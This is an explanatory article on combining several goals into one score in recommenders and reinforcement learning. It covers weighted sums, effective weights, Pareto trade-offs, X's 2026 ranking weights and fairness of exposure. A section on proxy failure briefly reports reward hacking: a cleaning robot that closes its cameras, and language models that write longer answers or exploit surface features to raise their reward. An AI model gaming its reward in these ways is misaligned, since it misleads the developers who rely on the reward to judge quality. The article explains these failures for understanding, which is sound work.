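# Multi-objective reward design in deployed AI systems: weights, trade-offs and proxy failures

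## What does it mean to combine several goals into one score?

Multi-objective reward design means deciding how several goals, such as usefulness, safety, fairness and revenue, together steer one AI system. It arises wherever software has to choose among alternatives using more than one criterion. Jannach (2022), in *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*, gives the example of a hotel-booking site, where one list has to serve a traveller who wants a cheap room near the centre, a hotel owner who wants to appear high on the list, and a site that earns more commission on more expensive rooms. Chatbots also have to serve several goals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers among the things it considers in training.

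Such goals do not always clash. Jannach cites work on music playlists in which making sequences more coherent sometimes also made recommendations more accurate. When goals do clash, someone has to decide how much of one to give up for another, and in many deployed systems that decision is expressed as a few numbers in a formula.

### Objectives and proxies

An *objective* is something the designer wants the system to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in its place in the computation. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) take a feed's objective to be the value an item would have for the user on reflection, rather than its immediate appeal. Server logs don't contain this value, but they do contain clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time, collectively called engagement.

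Of these actions, a long comment, a purchase or a completed survey is a clearer sign of what somebody wants than a click or an idle scroll, as Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Feeds*, a guide for platforms and policymakers. Engagement is attractive to platforms because it is easy to record. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a platform learns whether and how the user engaged with every post in a feed. Platforms have no such post-by-post record of users' satisfaction over months.

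*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this distinction for language models. For a prompt x and an answer y, the true objective is a function r\*(x, y) that nobody observes. Training uses a substitute r̃(x, y), which developers build from human ratings, another model's ratings or an automatic check. The two functions can give different values as long as they rank answers in the same order. Wang, Tian and colleagues use the term "reward misspecification" for cases where the rankings differ.

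### Two kinds of system that need one number

A recommender system picks items for a user, such as posts, videos or products. A fast first step narrows everything available to a list of candidates. The Knight First Amendment Institute puts this list at a few hundred items, while *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) reports about 2,000 per request at Pinterest. A slower model, the ranker, then predicts how likely the user is to click, save, reply and so on for each candidate, largely from how similar people treated similar items. A formula called an *aggregation rule* combines these predictions into one number, the *ranking score*. The feed shows the highest scores first, with some adjustments so that one author does not fill the screen. The system needs a single score per item because it must put the items in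 order, even when one post is more likely to get a like and another is more likely to get a reply.

Reinforcement learning, the second setting, trains a model by scoring its attempts. In OpenAI's description, the language model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate each one, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The *reward* is the number that training pushes the model to increase. It may come from a reward model (a second network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer), an AI judge, or a program that runs unit tests or checks a sum. Wang and colleagues observe that all of these reduce to one real number per answer. Training needs a single number for much the same reason a ranking does, because each update has to make a correct but rude answer either more likely or less likely.

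A ranker applies its weights after the model has made its predictions, so Pinterest can change the weights in a configuration file without retraining the model. In reinforcement learning, the weights affect the model's parameters during training, so changing them later usually means training again.

### The weighted sum

The commonest aggregation rule is the *weighted sum*:

S = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + wₖ·xₖ

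Each x is a proxy, and each w is its fixed weight. Milli and colleagues find this form in leaked TikTok documents and Twitter's published code, and say it is popular because employees can read it and adjust it by hand. Newer designs still use it. *ReAlign* (2026) trains a separate predictor for each objective, multiplies each prediction by a business weight that people set manually, and adds the results. *DCEO* (2026), a study of e-commerce search, starts from a variant that adds weighted logarithms of the predictions.

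Suppose a feed ranks posts by a weighted sum in which a like has weight 1 and a reply has weight 5. Post A has a 0.10 chance of a like, a 0.02 chance of a reply, and a quality score of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Post B has a 0.08 chance of a like, a 0.01 chance of a reply, and a quality score of 0.8. Without quality, A scores 0.10 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.20 and B scores 0.08 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.13, so A ranks first. If quality is added with weight q, A scores 0.20 + 0.3q and B scores 0.13 + 0.8q. The scores are equal at q = 0.07 / 0.5 = 0.14, and B ranks first only when q is higher than that. At q = 0.13, the designer can truthfully claim that the feed takes quality into account, but these two posts appear in the same order as they would if the feed ignored it.

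Only the ratios of the weights affect a ranking. Changing the weights from 1, 5 and 0.14 to 100, 500 and 14 multiplies every score by a hundred without changing the order. *Joint Optimization of Relevance and Engagement in Multi-Task Ranking for E-Commerce* (2026) can therefore require its four weights (for clicks, additions to the cart, purchases and relevance to the query) to add up to one without excluding any ranking they could otherwise produce. In *Ratings and rankings*, a study of country indices and university league tables, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) describe the ratio of two weights as a rate of substitution, meaning how much of one quantity makes up for the loss of one unit of another. In the example, a post that loses one percentage point of reply probability needs five more percentage points of like probability to keep its place.

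In the standard reinforcement learning method, the overall scale of the weights matters as well as their ratios. The method, as Wang and colleagues describe it, maximises the average reward minus β times a penalty that grows as the model drifts from the version it started from. Multiplying all the weights by ten keeps their ratios the same but makes the penalty count for a tenth as much relative to the reward.

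### Stated weight and effective weight

A goal can have a large weight and still have little influence on the total score. Three more posts illustrate this, this time with a weight of 1 for likes and 10 for a score that measures compliance with the platform's rules.

| Post | Chance of a like (weight 1) | Rule compliance (weight 10) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.30 | 0.970 | 10.00 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.972 | 9.92 |
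| E | 0.05 | 0.975 | 9.80 |

Compliance supplies at least 97% of every score, yet the scores rank the candidates in order of likes, which is the exact reverse of their order by compliance. This happens because the compliance term changes by only 0.05 from C to E, while the like term changes by 0.25. A term that is nearly the same for all candidates has little effect on their ranking, even if it makes up most of each score.

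A proxy's *effective weight* is its actual influence on the outcome. Psychometricians defined it in the 1960s as the covariance of the weighted term wᵢxᵢ with the total S, divided by the variance of S, a formula that Paruolo and colleagues restate. For the three posts, this gives 1.25 for likes and −0.25 for compliance. Partly because a negative weight looks odd, Paruolo and colleagues prefer to measure the share of the total's variance that would disappear, on average, if one component stayed fixed.

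Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a university dean who weights publications, teaching and administration equally. If the three are uncorrelated and publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications account for 7/9 of the variance in the final mark. (The paper gives 1/63 for each of the other two, which looks like a slip, since the shares must add up to one and each should therefore be 1/9.) Giving all three the same variance does not fully solve the problem. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each has a squared correlation of 0.66 with the final mark, against 0.23 for publications, because teaching and administration scores tend to rise and fall together. In the six published indices they examined, stated and measured importance often differed widely, and in many cases no set of non-negative weights could have made them match.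 *Purely analytic composites* (2026) gives an algebraic correction that makes each component's share of the variance equal its stated weight.

Ranking systems can be misread in the same way. In the e-commerce formula above, the relevance score runs from 0 to 2 and the three behavioural predictions from 0 to 1, so equal weights would not give them equal influence. At Pinterest, Zhou and colleagues report that two predictions supply almost 90% of the ranking score: the number of saves, and the number of times a user sees a Pin (Pinterest's word for a post) alongside a related one. They computed that share from the size of the weighted terms, and by this measure compliance would have dominated the table of three posts. Their experiments provide stronger evidence of influence, because user behaviour changed when they varied the two weights.

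### Trade-offs and Pareto-optimal options

In those experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained a model that chooses the two weights for each request. A parameter, α, controls how much the model favours related-Pin views at the expense of saves. They tested three settings of α on live traffic for two weeks, each on 1% of the home feed, and compared them with the existing fixed weights.

| Option | Saves | Related-Pin views | Pareto-optimal among these four? |
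|---|---|---|---|
| Existing weights | 0 | 0 | No: α = 0.24 is better on both |
| α = 0.17 | +2.26% | −0.21% | Yes |
| α = 0.21 | +1.35% | −0.04% | Yes |
| α = 0.24 | +0.66% | +0.30% | Yes |

One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. An option is *Pareto-optimal* if nothing dominates it, so any option that does better on one objective does worse on another. Taking the figures at face value (a change of −0.04% is close to none), Pinterest had no reason on these two measures to keep its old weights. The data don't show which of the other three settings is best, because that depends on how many related-Pin views a save is worth, which is a business judgement.

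A weighted sum makes that judgement explicit. If all the weights are positive, the option with the highest sum is Pareto-optimal, because any option that dominated it would have a higher sum. If a percentage point of saves in the table has weight 1, α = 0.17 comes first when the weight on related-Pin views is below about 3.1, and α = 0.24 comes first when it is above that. No weight puts the middle setting first, even though no other setting dominates it, which is a known limit of weighted sums.

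### When the proxy becomes the target

Proxies become less reliable measures of posts and answers once a system starts to maximise them, and the arithmetic above does not account for this. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and based on his 1975 remarks on monetary policy, is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". YouTube, for example, ranked videos by the chance of a click until 2012. Clicks were a reasonable sign of interest until people started working to produce them. As the Knight First Amendment Institute recounts, thumbnails designed to attract clicks became ubiquitous. The company then switched to ranking by expected watch time.

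*Reward hacking* is the same failure in a system that learns, where the reward rises while what the designer wanted gets worse. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) retells the standard example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and closes its cameras. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes language models that raise their reward by writing longer answers. It also describes an experiment in which one model repeatedly judged another's output, and the judged score could keep rising while the true quality fell. According to Wang and colleagues, a higher reward mostly goes with better answers early in training, but further optimisation pushes the model towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data. The reward model's scores for those answers depend more on surface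 features such as tone and formatting.

In a feed, publishers also put pressure on the ranking score by adapting to whatever raises it. Milli and colleagues model each predicted behaviour as a sum of four parts: the item's true value to the user, a bias specific to that behaviour (people click on things they do not value), random prediction error, and the effort the producer puts into provoking the behaviour, for instance with a misleading headline. Only true value belongs in the objective, but the weight multiplies all four parts, so a higher weight on a behaviour that is easy to provoke also gives producers more reason to provoke it.

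## How does a social feed weigh its goals?

Most platforms keep the weights in their ranking formulas secret, so outsiders can only guess how strongly a feed rewards replies or penalizes complaints. But on 13 August 2026, X (formerly Twitter) added the weights used by For You, the feed users see when they open the app, to a public code repository, x-algorithm. An earlier release, in May, covered the system's design but not its settings, according to *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026).

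### From candidates to scores

X builds the feed each time a user requests it. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report on the release, describes a system called Thunder that supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Two other systems, Phoenix and SimClusters, look for posts from other accounts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walkthrough of the code, puts the pool at a few thousand candidates. Fifty remain after scoring, and X shows the user 35 of them. The other 15 are spares in case checks after ranking remove a few posts.

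Before scoring posts, X discards duplicates, posts the viewer has already seen, and posts from accounts the viewer has blocked or muted. A transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) then makes about sixty predictions for each remaining post. Most are probabilities that this viewer will take an action, such as liking the post, copying its link or reporting it. Others are amounts, such as the number of seconds the viewer will spend looking at the post. The post's score is a weighted sum of all these predictions.

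The model scores each post without comparing it with the other candidates, so the scores can be reused. X stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, and a user who refreshes the feed within that time may get a selection from the same pool. Separate scoring also means that the sum cannot account for goals that concern the whole feed, such as variety, so X handles those in later steps.

### The weights of August 2026

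| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message (each) | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Share by other means | 2 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 |
| Open a link in the post | 0.2 |
| Open a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Viewing time, per second | 0.004 |
| Visit the author's profile | 0 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
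| Choose "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

Foreground Digital copied these values from X's parameter file, and Antipov gives the same figures wherever the two lists overlap.

People soon divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and wrongly claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. According to Antipov, X's developers added a comment to the code on 14 August to correct this. Each weight multiplies the probability that one viewer will act, not the number of people who have already acted. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so its weight has to be large for it to affect the score.

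An example with invented probabilities shows how this works. Suppose the model makes these predictions about one viewer and a post, F:

| Action | Weight | Probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.05 | +0.0250 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.004 | +0.0200 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.0005 | +0.0100 |
| Not interested | −43.2 | 0.0004 | −0.0173 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00005 | −0.0117 |
| **Total** | | | **+0.0260** |

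Here the viewer is a thousand times as likely to like the post as to report it, and the possible report subtracts a little under half of what the possible like adds. The two would cancel if a like were only 468 times as likely as a report. Now suppose this viewer dislikes this kind of post and is ten times as likely to report it. The chance of a report is still only one in 2,000, but the report term becomes −0.117 and the total falls to about −0.079. The large weight therefore matters for posts that a particular viewer is unusually likely to report.

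Conversely, viewing time has the smallest nonzero weight in the table, but a prediction of ten seconds adds 10 × 0.004 = 0.04, more than the like term in the example. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns that such sums are only arithmetic on the weights, because the real contribution also depends on how X scales the model's outputs.

The table is therefore a poor guide to what X values. According to Foreground Digital, a comment above the weights in X's file says that they reflect both how much X values an action and how often it happens. A copied link has forty times the weight of a like partly because few people copy links. An outsider would need to know how the predicted probabilities vary across posts to separate the two influences and work out the effective weight of each term.

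The reply weight also depends on who wrote the post. When the viewer and the author follow each other, X raises the reply weight for the author's original posts from 5 to 20. For Post F, this would raise the reply term from 0.02 to 0.08 and more than triple the total. The rule adds almost nothing to the total for a friend's post that the viewer is unlikely to answer.

### Adjustments after the sum

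*A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists five adjustments that X makes, in a fixed order, to turn the weighted sum into the final ranking score.

X first maps all negative totals into a narrow band just above zero, keeping these posts in the same order and below every other post. Without this step, later adjustments that multiply scores by fractions would raise negative scores. For example, 0.75 × (−0.08) is −0.06.

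X can then give new authors a chance by lifting one post to around the 15th or 16th place in the feed. The post must have fewer than 1,000 views and come from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers. Without a step like this, the ranking of a post that nobody has seen would depend entirely on the model's predictions.

The third adjustment prevents one author from filling the feed. An author's highest-placed post keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5%, the next 43.75% and the fourth 34%, and no post keeps less than 25%. These figures fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹ for an author's nth post. Before this adjustment, an author's fourth post needs nearly three times the score of another author's first post to rank beside it.

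X next multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75. Replies and reposts get the same discount, even from accounts the viewer follows. Last, a procedure called a determinantal point process picks a varied set from roughly the top 150 posts by penalising posts that are too similar to one another. A setting, now 0.65, controls the balance between score and variety, from 0 (only variety counts) to 1 (only the score counts).

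Together these steps give up some predicted engagement for goals that are not in the weights. X then sorts the ranked posts by whether an advert could safely appear next to them, and it may move ordinary posts to make the adverts fit.

### How the weights have changed

Some of Twitter's weights have changed considerably relative to one another since 2023. In the 2023 list, which the software vendor PostEverywhere reproduces from Twitter's documentation, a like had weight 0.5 and a repost 1, the same as in August 2026. A reply had weight 13.5, a reply that the post's author then engaged with had 75, negative feedback had −74 and a report had −369. A reply was worth 27 likes in 2023 and 10 in August 2026, while the penalty for a report fell from the equivalent of 738 likes to 468. Copying a link, now the action with the highest positive weight, is not in the 2023 list. These comparisons are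 rough because a different model now makes the predictions.

Secondary accounts of the 2023 formula contain mistakes. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, equates a reply with 27 reposts, but the published weights make it 13.5 reposts, or 27 likes. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, a doctoral researcher describes the old system as counting actual likes and shares. But Li and Gao (2026) rebuilt the ranker from the published code in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* and describe a weighted sum of predicted probabilities, like today's.

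TikTok's formula is also a weighted sum. The version that the New York Times published in 2021, from a leaked internal document, adds up the predicted chance of a like, the predicted chance of a comment, the expected playing time and the chance that the user plays the video at all, each multiplied by a weight. The weights appear as symbols instead of numbers, so readers can see which proxies TikTok used but not how it traded them off.

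Even exact weights soon go out of date. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that platforms adjust their weights frequently, and that Twitter had already updated the 2023 file once by the time of writing. Twitter then stopped updating the published code. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), Musk announced a new release in January 2026 and promised to repeat it every four weeks.

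X has changed the weights several times since August 2026. One user who compares successive releases reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.27 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 by early December. The penalty grew by 29% in all.

These changes increased the penalty for choosing "not interested", but it became lighter relative to likes, and only the ratios of the weights affect a ranking. Over the same months, the weight on a like rose 42%, from 0.5 to 0.708. One "not interested" offset about 86 likes in August and about 79 in December. The ratio was 75 just before the December release, so that release made the penalty heavier relative to likes, though still lighter than in August.

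When X raised the weight on likes, it also made every weight it left unchanged smaller relative to likes. A copied link had counted as much as 40 likes and now counted as much as 28, while a report went from 468 likes to 331. With the new weights for likes and "not interested", and the other weights unchanged, Post F would score 0.0314 instead of 0.0260, because the like term would grow by more than the "not interested" penalty.

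### How quality enters the score

None of the published weights applies directly to a post's quality, although platforms say they care about more than reactions. Meta's *Ranking and Content* describes Facebook's goal as showing people posts they find valuable. A platform can include quality in the ranking as another term in the sum, as a multiplier, or as a filter, and the choice affects how easily engagement can outweigh quality.

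One possible term is a predicted survey answer. The platform asks some users about a post, for example whether it was worth their time, trains a model to predict everyone else's answers, and gives that prediction a weight. Survey answers are clearer signals than clicks, but they are far scarcer, so the model has much less data to learn from. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) notes that people comment both on things they like and on things they dislike, so comments alone cannot replace surveys. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that when X shows a survey, it puts it in the 12th place in the feed, but none of the twenty weights that Foreground Digital lists is for a predicted survey answer.

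Without such a term, a platform can give more weight to actions that seem to indicate quality. Li and Gao suggest that this is why replies had such a high weight in 2023, since writing one takes more effort than pressing a button. They have some evidence that replies are linked to quality. In a collection of posts about the 2024 US election, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement with posts that linked to low-credibility sites, compared with 46.4% for posts with the same total engagement that linked to high-credibility sites.

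Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a study of 715 X users, points the other way. It reports that people are more likely to engage with posts they disagree with, and that For You tends to amplify posts that conflict with the values users stated in a survey. The findings are compatible because they concern different objectives. Replies may be a fair sign that a post links to a reliable source but a poor sign that the reader is glad to have seen it, so no single weight on replies can be right for both purposes.

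A quality classifier judges the post itself instead of the viewer's likely reaction. X uses Grok, its own language model, for this. Bekavac and Mayer's *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found code in the 2025 version of X's older repository that can attach 13 Grok annotations to each post. The code uses some to filter gore, adult content, spam and violence, and others in the ranking model or in a multiplier on the score. The labels include "slop" and "low quality", which X's release does not define. Bekavac and Mayer point out that language models carry social and political biases that could systematically disadvantage some speakers. The annotations are off by default in the code, and outsiders cannot see whether X has turned them on.

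X's newest labels apply this method to producers who provoke reactions to rise in the ranking. The user who tracks the releases reports that Grok now labels posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description, predicted replies do not count towards the ranking of a post labelled as fishing for replies, and equivalent rules apply to shares and clicks. The labels were switched off when X added them on 19 November. Since the early December release, the system has looked up the labels of the top 200 posts while building a feed. But the public code lacks the final switch inside the ranking step, so nobody outside X can confirm that the labels already affect the ranking.

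If the rule is live, it is more precise than a change of weight. Cutting the reply weight from 13.5 to 5 made every reply count for less, including replies in real conversations, while the label removes the credit only from posts that Grok classifies as bait. Labelling Post F as fishing for replies would remove 0.02 of its total score of 0.026. However, a classifier mistake can now remove most of a post's score, and authors have a new incentive to provoke replies in ways that Grok does not detect.

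A filter removes any post that fails it, however much engagement the system predicts. X applies different filters depending on whether the viewer follows the author. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that apply only to posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. Among them are "high-recall" spam checks, which X tunes to catch as much spam as possible even though they flag more innocent posts. Those mistakes are easier to accept in recommendations than in posts from people the user has chosen to follow. Antipov notes that these extra checks can explain why a post sometimes keeps getting reactions from the author's regular audience but stops reaching new viewers. The repository also contains a filter that removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with Brazil's election law.

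### What the published weights leave hidden

X's published weights may no longer show how its feed treats paying users. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a Blue badge, which anyone can buy through a subscription, by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who did not. Bekavac and Mayer found that in the 2025 version these multipliers were either gone or in code that no longer runs. But the ranking model still takes the author's badge as an input. It may have learned to raise its predictions for these authors, lower them, or ignore the badge, and the published weights would be the same in each case.

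The August 2026 release is more complete than the code that Bekavac and Mayer audited. It includes the software that trains and runs the ranking model, along with synthetic data for experiments. Outsiders can study how the model learns, but without X's user data they cannot reproduce its predictions for real people.

The weights in a repository may also differ from those in use. In the 2025 code, Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights all set to 0.0, because X supplied the real values at runtime and could give different values to different groups in an experiment. They traced 13 places where the running system depended on a model, label list or setting that X had not published. They also found old code, referring to 36 settings, that the current feed no longer used. A reader who overlooked this could have described mechanisms that X had already abandoned. Publishing the weights in August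 2026 closed one of these gaps, but it did not give outsiders a way to confirm that X runs the published code or to find out which users receive other values in experiments.

Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reports that X withholds the Grok systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, on the grounds that spammers would use them to avoid detection. Publishing a filter does make it easier to evade, but these systems can affect a post's reach more than any of the published weights, because a post that fails a filter never appears in the ranking. As a partial substitute, X offers a page called Under the Hood, where authors can look up the labels X put on their accounts and posts over the past month. The page is in a pilot phase, open to a random selection of accounts that are at least a year old and have posted at least ten times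 in that month. Authors in the pilot can find out that a label is limiting a post's reach, but they cannot check the criteria Grok used to apply it.

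## How can fairness enter a score made for single items?

A ranker can predict whether a viewer will like a post, and a classifier can estimate the post's quality, but neither can measure a feed's fairness from a single post. Fairness depends on how a platform distributes something, such as exposure, across many posts, creators or users. When one post moves up, another moves down, so a creator's exposure depends on the competing posts as well as on the score of their own post.

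Creators, sellers and job applicants want exposure, the attention that a place in the ranking brings, while users want useful recommendations. A feed can divide attention evenly among creators and still serve one group of users badly, so fairness needs a separate measure for each side.

### Exposure and merit

*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) defines a position's exposure as the fraction of users who look at it. In the paper's experiments, exposure falls with position j as 1/log(1 + j), a standard discount in search research. With base-2 logarithms, the first four positions get 1, 0.631, 0.5 and 0.431. Suppose a feed ranks two posts from large creators (L1 and L2) and two from small creators (S1 and S2) by merit, here their predicted value to the user.

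| Position | Post | Merit | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L1 | 0.82 | 1.000 |
| 2 | L2 | 0.80 | 0.631 |
| 3 | S1 | 0.78 | 0.500 |
| 4 | S2 | 0.76 | 0.431 |

On average, the large creators' posts have about 5% more merit than the small creators' posts (0.81 versus 0.77) but get 75% more exposure (0.815 versus 0.465).

One standard, demographic parity, requires the same average exposure for both groups. Another requires exposure in proportion to merit, so that exposure divided by merit is the same for both. Here the large creators get 0.815 / 0.81 = 1.01 and the small creators 0.465 / 0.77 = 0.60, so this ranking meets neither standard. Singh and Joachims also consider a third, which requires each group's clicks to be in proportion to its merit. This standard is closer to what creators earn, since clicks depend on both exposure and relevance.

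Both quantities in these ratios are proxies. Platforms usually cannot observe worthiness and have to use scores instead, as Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023) note in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*. Those scores can be biased. In an example from Singh and Joachims, an applicant's relevance is the share of employers who find that applicant suitable. The women's average is 0.03 below the men's, and Singh and Joachims acknowledge in a footnote that the whole gap may come from 3% of employers being biased against women. Allocating exposure in proportion to such a score would pass on the bias. Position is also an imperfect proxy for attention. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that visually prominent items draw more attention than their position predicts.

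### Four ways to change the ranking

The simplest change is a fixed bonus for small creators, which fits into any weighted sum. In the example it has these effects:

| Bonus | Order | Average exposure, large creators | Average exposure, small creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | L1, L2, S1, S2 | 0.815 | 0.465 |
| 0.02 to 0.04 | L1, S1, L2, S2 | 0.750 | 0.531 |
| 0.04 to 0.06 | S1, L1, S2, L2 | 0.531 | 0.750 |
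| Above 0.06 | S1, S2, L1, L2 | 0.465 | 0.815 |

As the bonus passes 0.04, the advantage jumps from the large creators to the small ones, and no bonus gives the two groups equal exposure. The bonus sets how much predicted value the platform will give up to move a small creator's post, but the resulting exposure also depends on how close the scores are. If the groups were 0.3 apart, a bonus of 0.05 would change nothing. Averaged over millions of requests, exposure would change more gradually with the bonus, but a new prediction model with more widely spread scores could still remove the bonus's effect even if the bonus stayed the same.

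Re-ranking works on the finished list. Singh and Joachims describe an earlier method that requires a minimum share of the protected group in every top segment of the ranking, such as the top 10 and the top 20. If half of the first two posts and half of all four must come from small creators, the order becomes L1, S1, L2, S2. This guarantees small creators places, but the large creators still get 41% more exposure. X's lift for new authors is also a re-ranking step. Such steps are easy to add because they don't change the prediction model. However, the survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) reports that building fairness into training usually loses less accuracy than correcting for it afterwards.

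With a constraint on the whole ranking, unlike with a bonus, the designer fixes the division of exposure and the system finds the most useful ranking that satisfies it. No single order of the four posts gives the two groups equal exposure. The most even split gives one group positions 1 and 4, with an average exposure of 0.715, and the other group positions 2 and 3, with an average of 0.565.

Singh and Joachims randomise over rankings. They treat the probability of each item appearing at each position as an unknown. These probabilities must add up to one for every item and for every position, and the fairness rule is one more linear equation. A standard linear program then finds the probabilities with the highest expected utility (merit multiplied by exposure, added over the items). A second procedure breaks the result down into ordinary rankings, each with a probability, and the system draws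 one for each request.

In the example, the system could show L1, S1, L2, S2 in 57% of cases and S1, L1, S2, L2 in the other 43%. Average exposure would then be 0.657 for large creators and 0.624 for small ones, in proportion to merit, and utility would fall by 0.5%. An even split between the two rankings would make exposure equal and reduce utility by 0.6%.

Fairness lowers utility only slightly here because the posts are nearly equally good. Singh and Joachims find the same with six job applicants, three men and three women, whose average relevance differs by only 0.03. Ranking by relevance gives the women about 45% less exposure when calculated with the paper's own discount, though its introduction says 30%. Demographic parity lowers the utility of the ranking from 3.8193 to 3.8031, or 0.4%. But parity does not take merit into account. If the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, it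 would produce the same mixture of rankings, and utility would fall by about 21%.

Randomising has drawbacks that these utility figures do not measure. The guarantee holds only on average, which means little to an applicant if a single employer looks at a single ranking. Users may also find it odd when identical searches return different results, so Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity. A group constraint also does not control how exposure is divided within the group, so one small creator could get nearly all of it. Their method can treat each item as its own group, but this adds many more constraints.

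### Measured trade-offs

Mehrotra, McInerney and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Fair Marketplace*, studied the trade-off at Spotify, where listeners want relevant music and artists want a fair chance of being heard. They compared several policies for choosing recommendations. According to *Fairness in Ranking*, one takes a weighted sum of relevance and fairness, one chooses between the two goals at random with a set probability, and one selects for fairness only among options that are relevant enough. These correspond roughly to the bonus, the randomised ranking and the constraint.

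Mehrotra and colleagues used existing data to estimate how satisfied users would have been under each policy, instead of running an A/B test for each one. Such counterfactual estimates commonly reweight old records. If the old system recommended an album in 10% of similar sessions and a new policy would do so in 20%, each recorded session with that album counts twice. Mehrotra and colleagues report a substantial gain in fairness to artists "without noticeable decline in user satisfaction". They also propose a policy that gives fairer recommendations more often to listeners who tolerate them well. The estimates are good evidence that Spotify could have spread exposure more widely with little immediate loss of user satisfaction. They are weaker evidence about later effects, because records made under the old policy contain no data on how artists or listeners would adapt to a new one.

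Amazon's music service used similar estimates to decide how much strategically important content, such as new releases, to blend into its stations. *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation of Content Blending in Station-Based Music Experiences* describes how the team chose the blend with the highest engagement among those that kept successful plays of new releases at their existing level. That requirement was in practice a constraint, although it protected a business goal rather than a standard of fairness.

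Two recent live tests also found that wider exposure need not reduce engagement. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes a system for Spotify's home page that learns which mix of content types suits each user at a particular time of day or on a particular device. The system improved engagement, especially with under-represented types such as podcasts. *Rethinking ANN-based Retrieval* (2026) describes a seven-day A/B test of a new way to retrieve candidates for a video recommender. Views of videos with under 5,000 past views rose 279%, views of those with over 100,000 fell 2%, and explicit engagement such as likes and shares rose 0.08%.

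Neither change was meant to make the system fairer to creators, and most of the inequality remained despite the 279% increase. If total views stayed about the same and no other group of videos lost views, the least-viewed videos had less than 1% as many views as the most popular group before the change and less than 3% afterwards.

Engagement metrics may also fail to reflect what users notice about such changes. In a study led by Ungruh (2024), people judged music recommendations that promoted less popular items, and their satisfaction did not fall. Listeners knew less of the music recommended by the method designed for fairness to the items, but they discovered more.

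### Why fair models can make an unfair system

A common way to check fairness to users is to test whether each model predicts equally well for every group. Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2024) show in *From Models to Systems* why this is not enough in a recommender that combines several models.

Suppose a job site predicts clicks and applications perfectly for everyone. Job P has a 0.5 chance of a click and a 0.1 chance of an application, and job Q has chances of 0.3 and 0.2. The majority, 80% of users, value the two actions equally, with a weight of 0.5 each. The minority care more about jobs worth applying for, with a weight of 0.2 on clicks and 0.8 on applications.

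| Job shown to everyone | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.276 |
| Q | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.244 |

If all users share one set of weights, they all see the same job. Tuning those weights for the highest average selects P, which suits the majority. Better prediction cannot help because the predictions are already perfect. Separate weights for each group would solve the problem, but platforms avoid them because treating people differently by demographic group raises its own legal and ethical concerns.

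Hsu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap in utility between users who look alike to the system but belong to different groups. Improving the models lowers only one part of this limit, which is prediction error multiplied by the difference in the groups' preferences. The rest depends on how far the system's weights are from each group's preferences.

A second theorem puts a minimum on the gap that remains when the retrieval step finds worse candidates for one group, even if all later steps are ideal. The printed proof does not establish this minimum, because it subtracts one upper limit from another. Poor retrieval does still cause a gap, since no weight can put a suitable job first for someone if the retrieval step never finds it.

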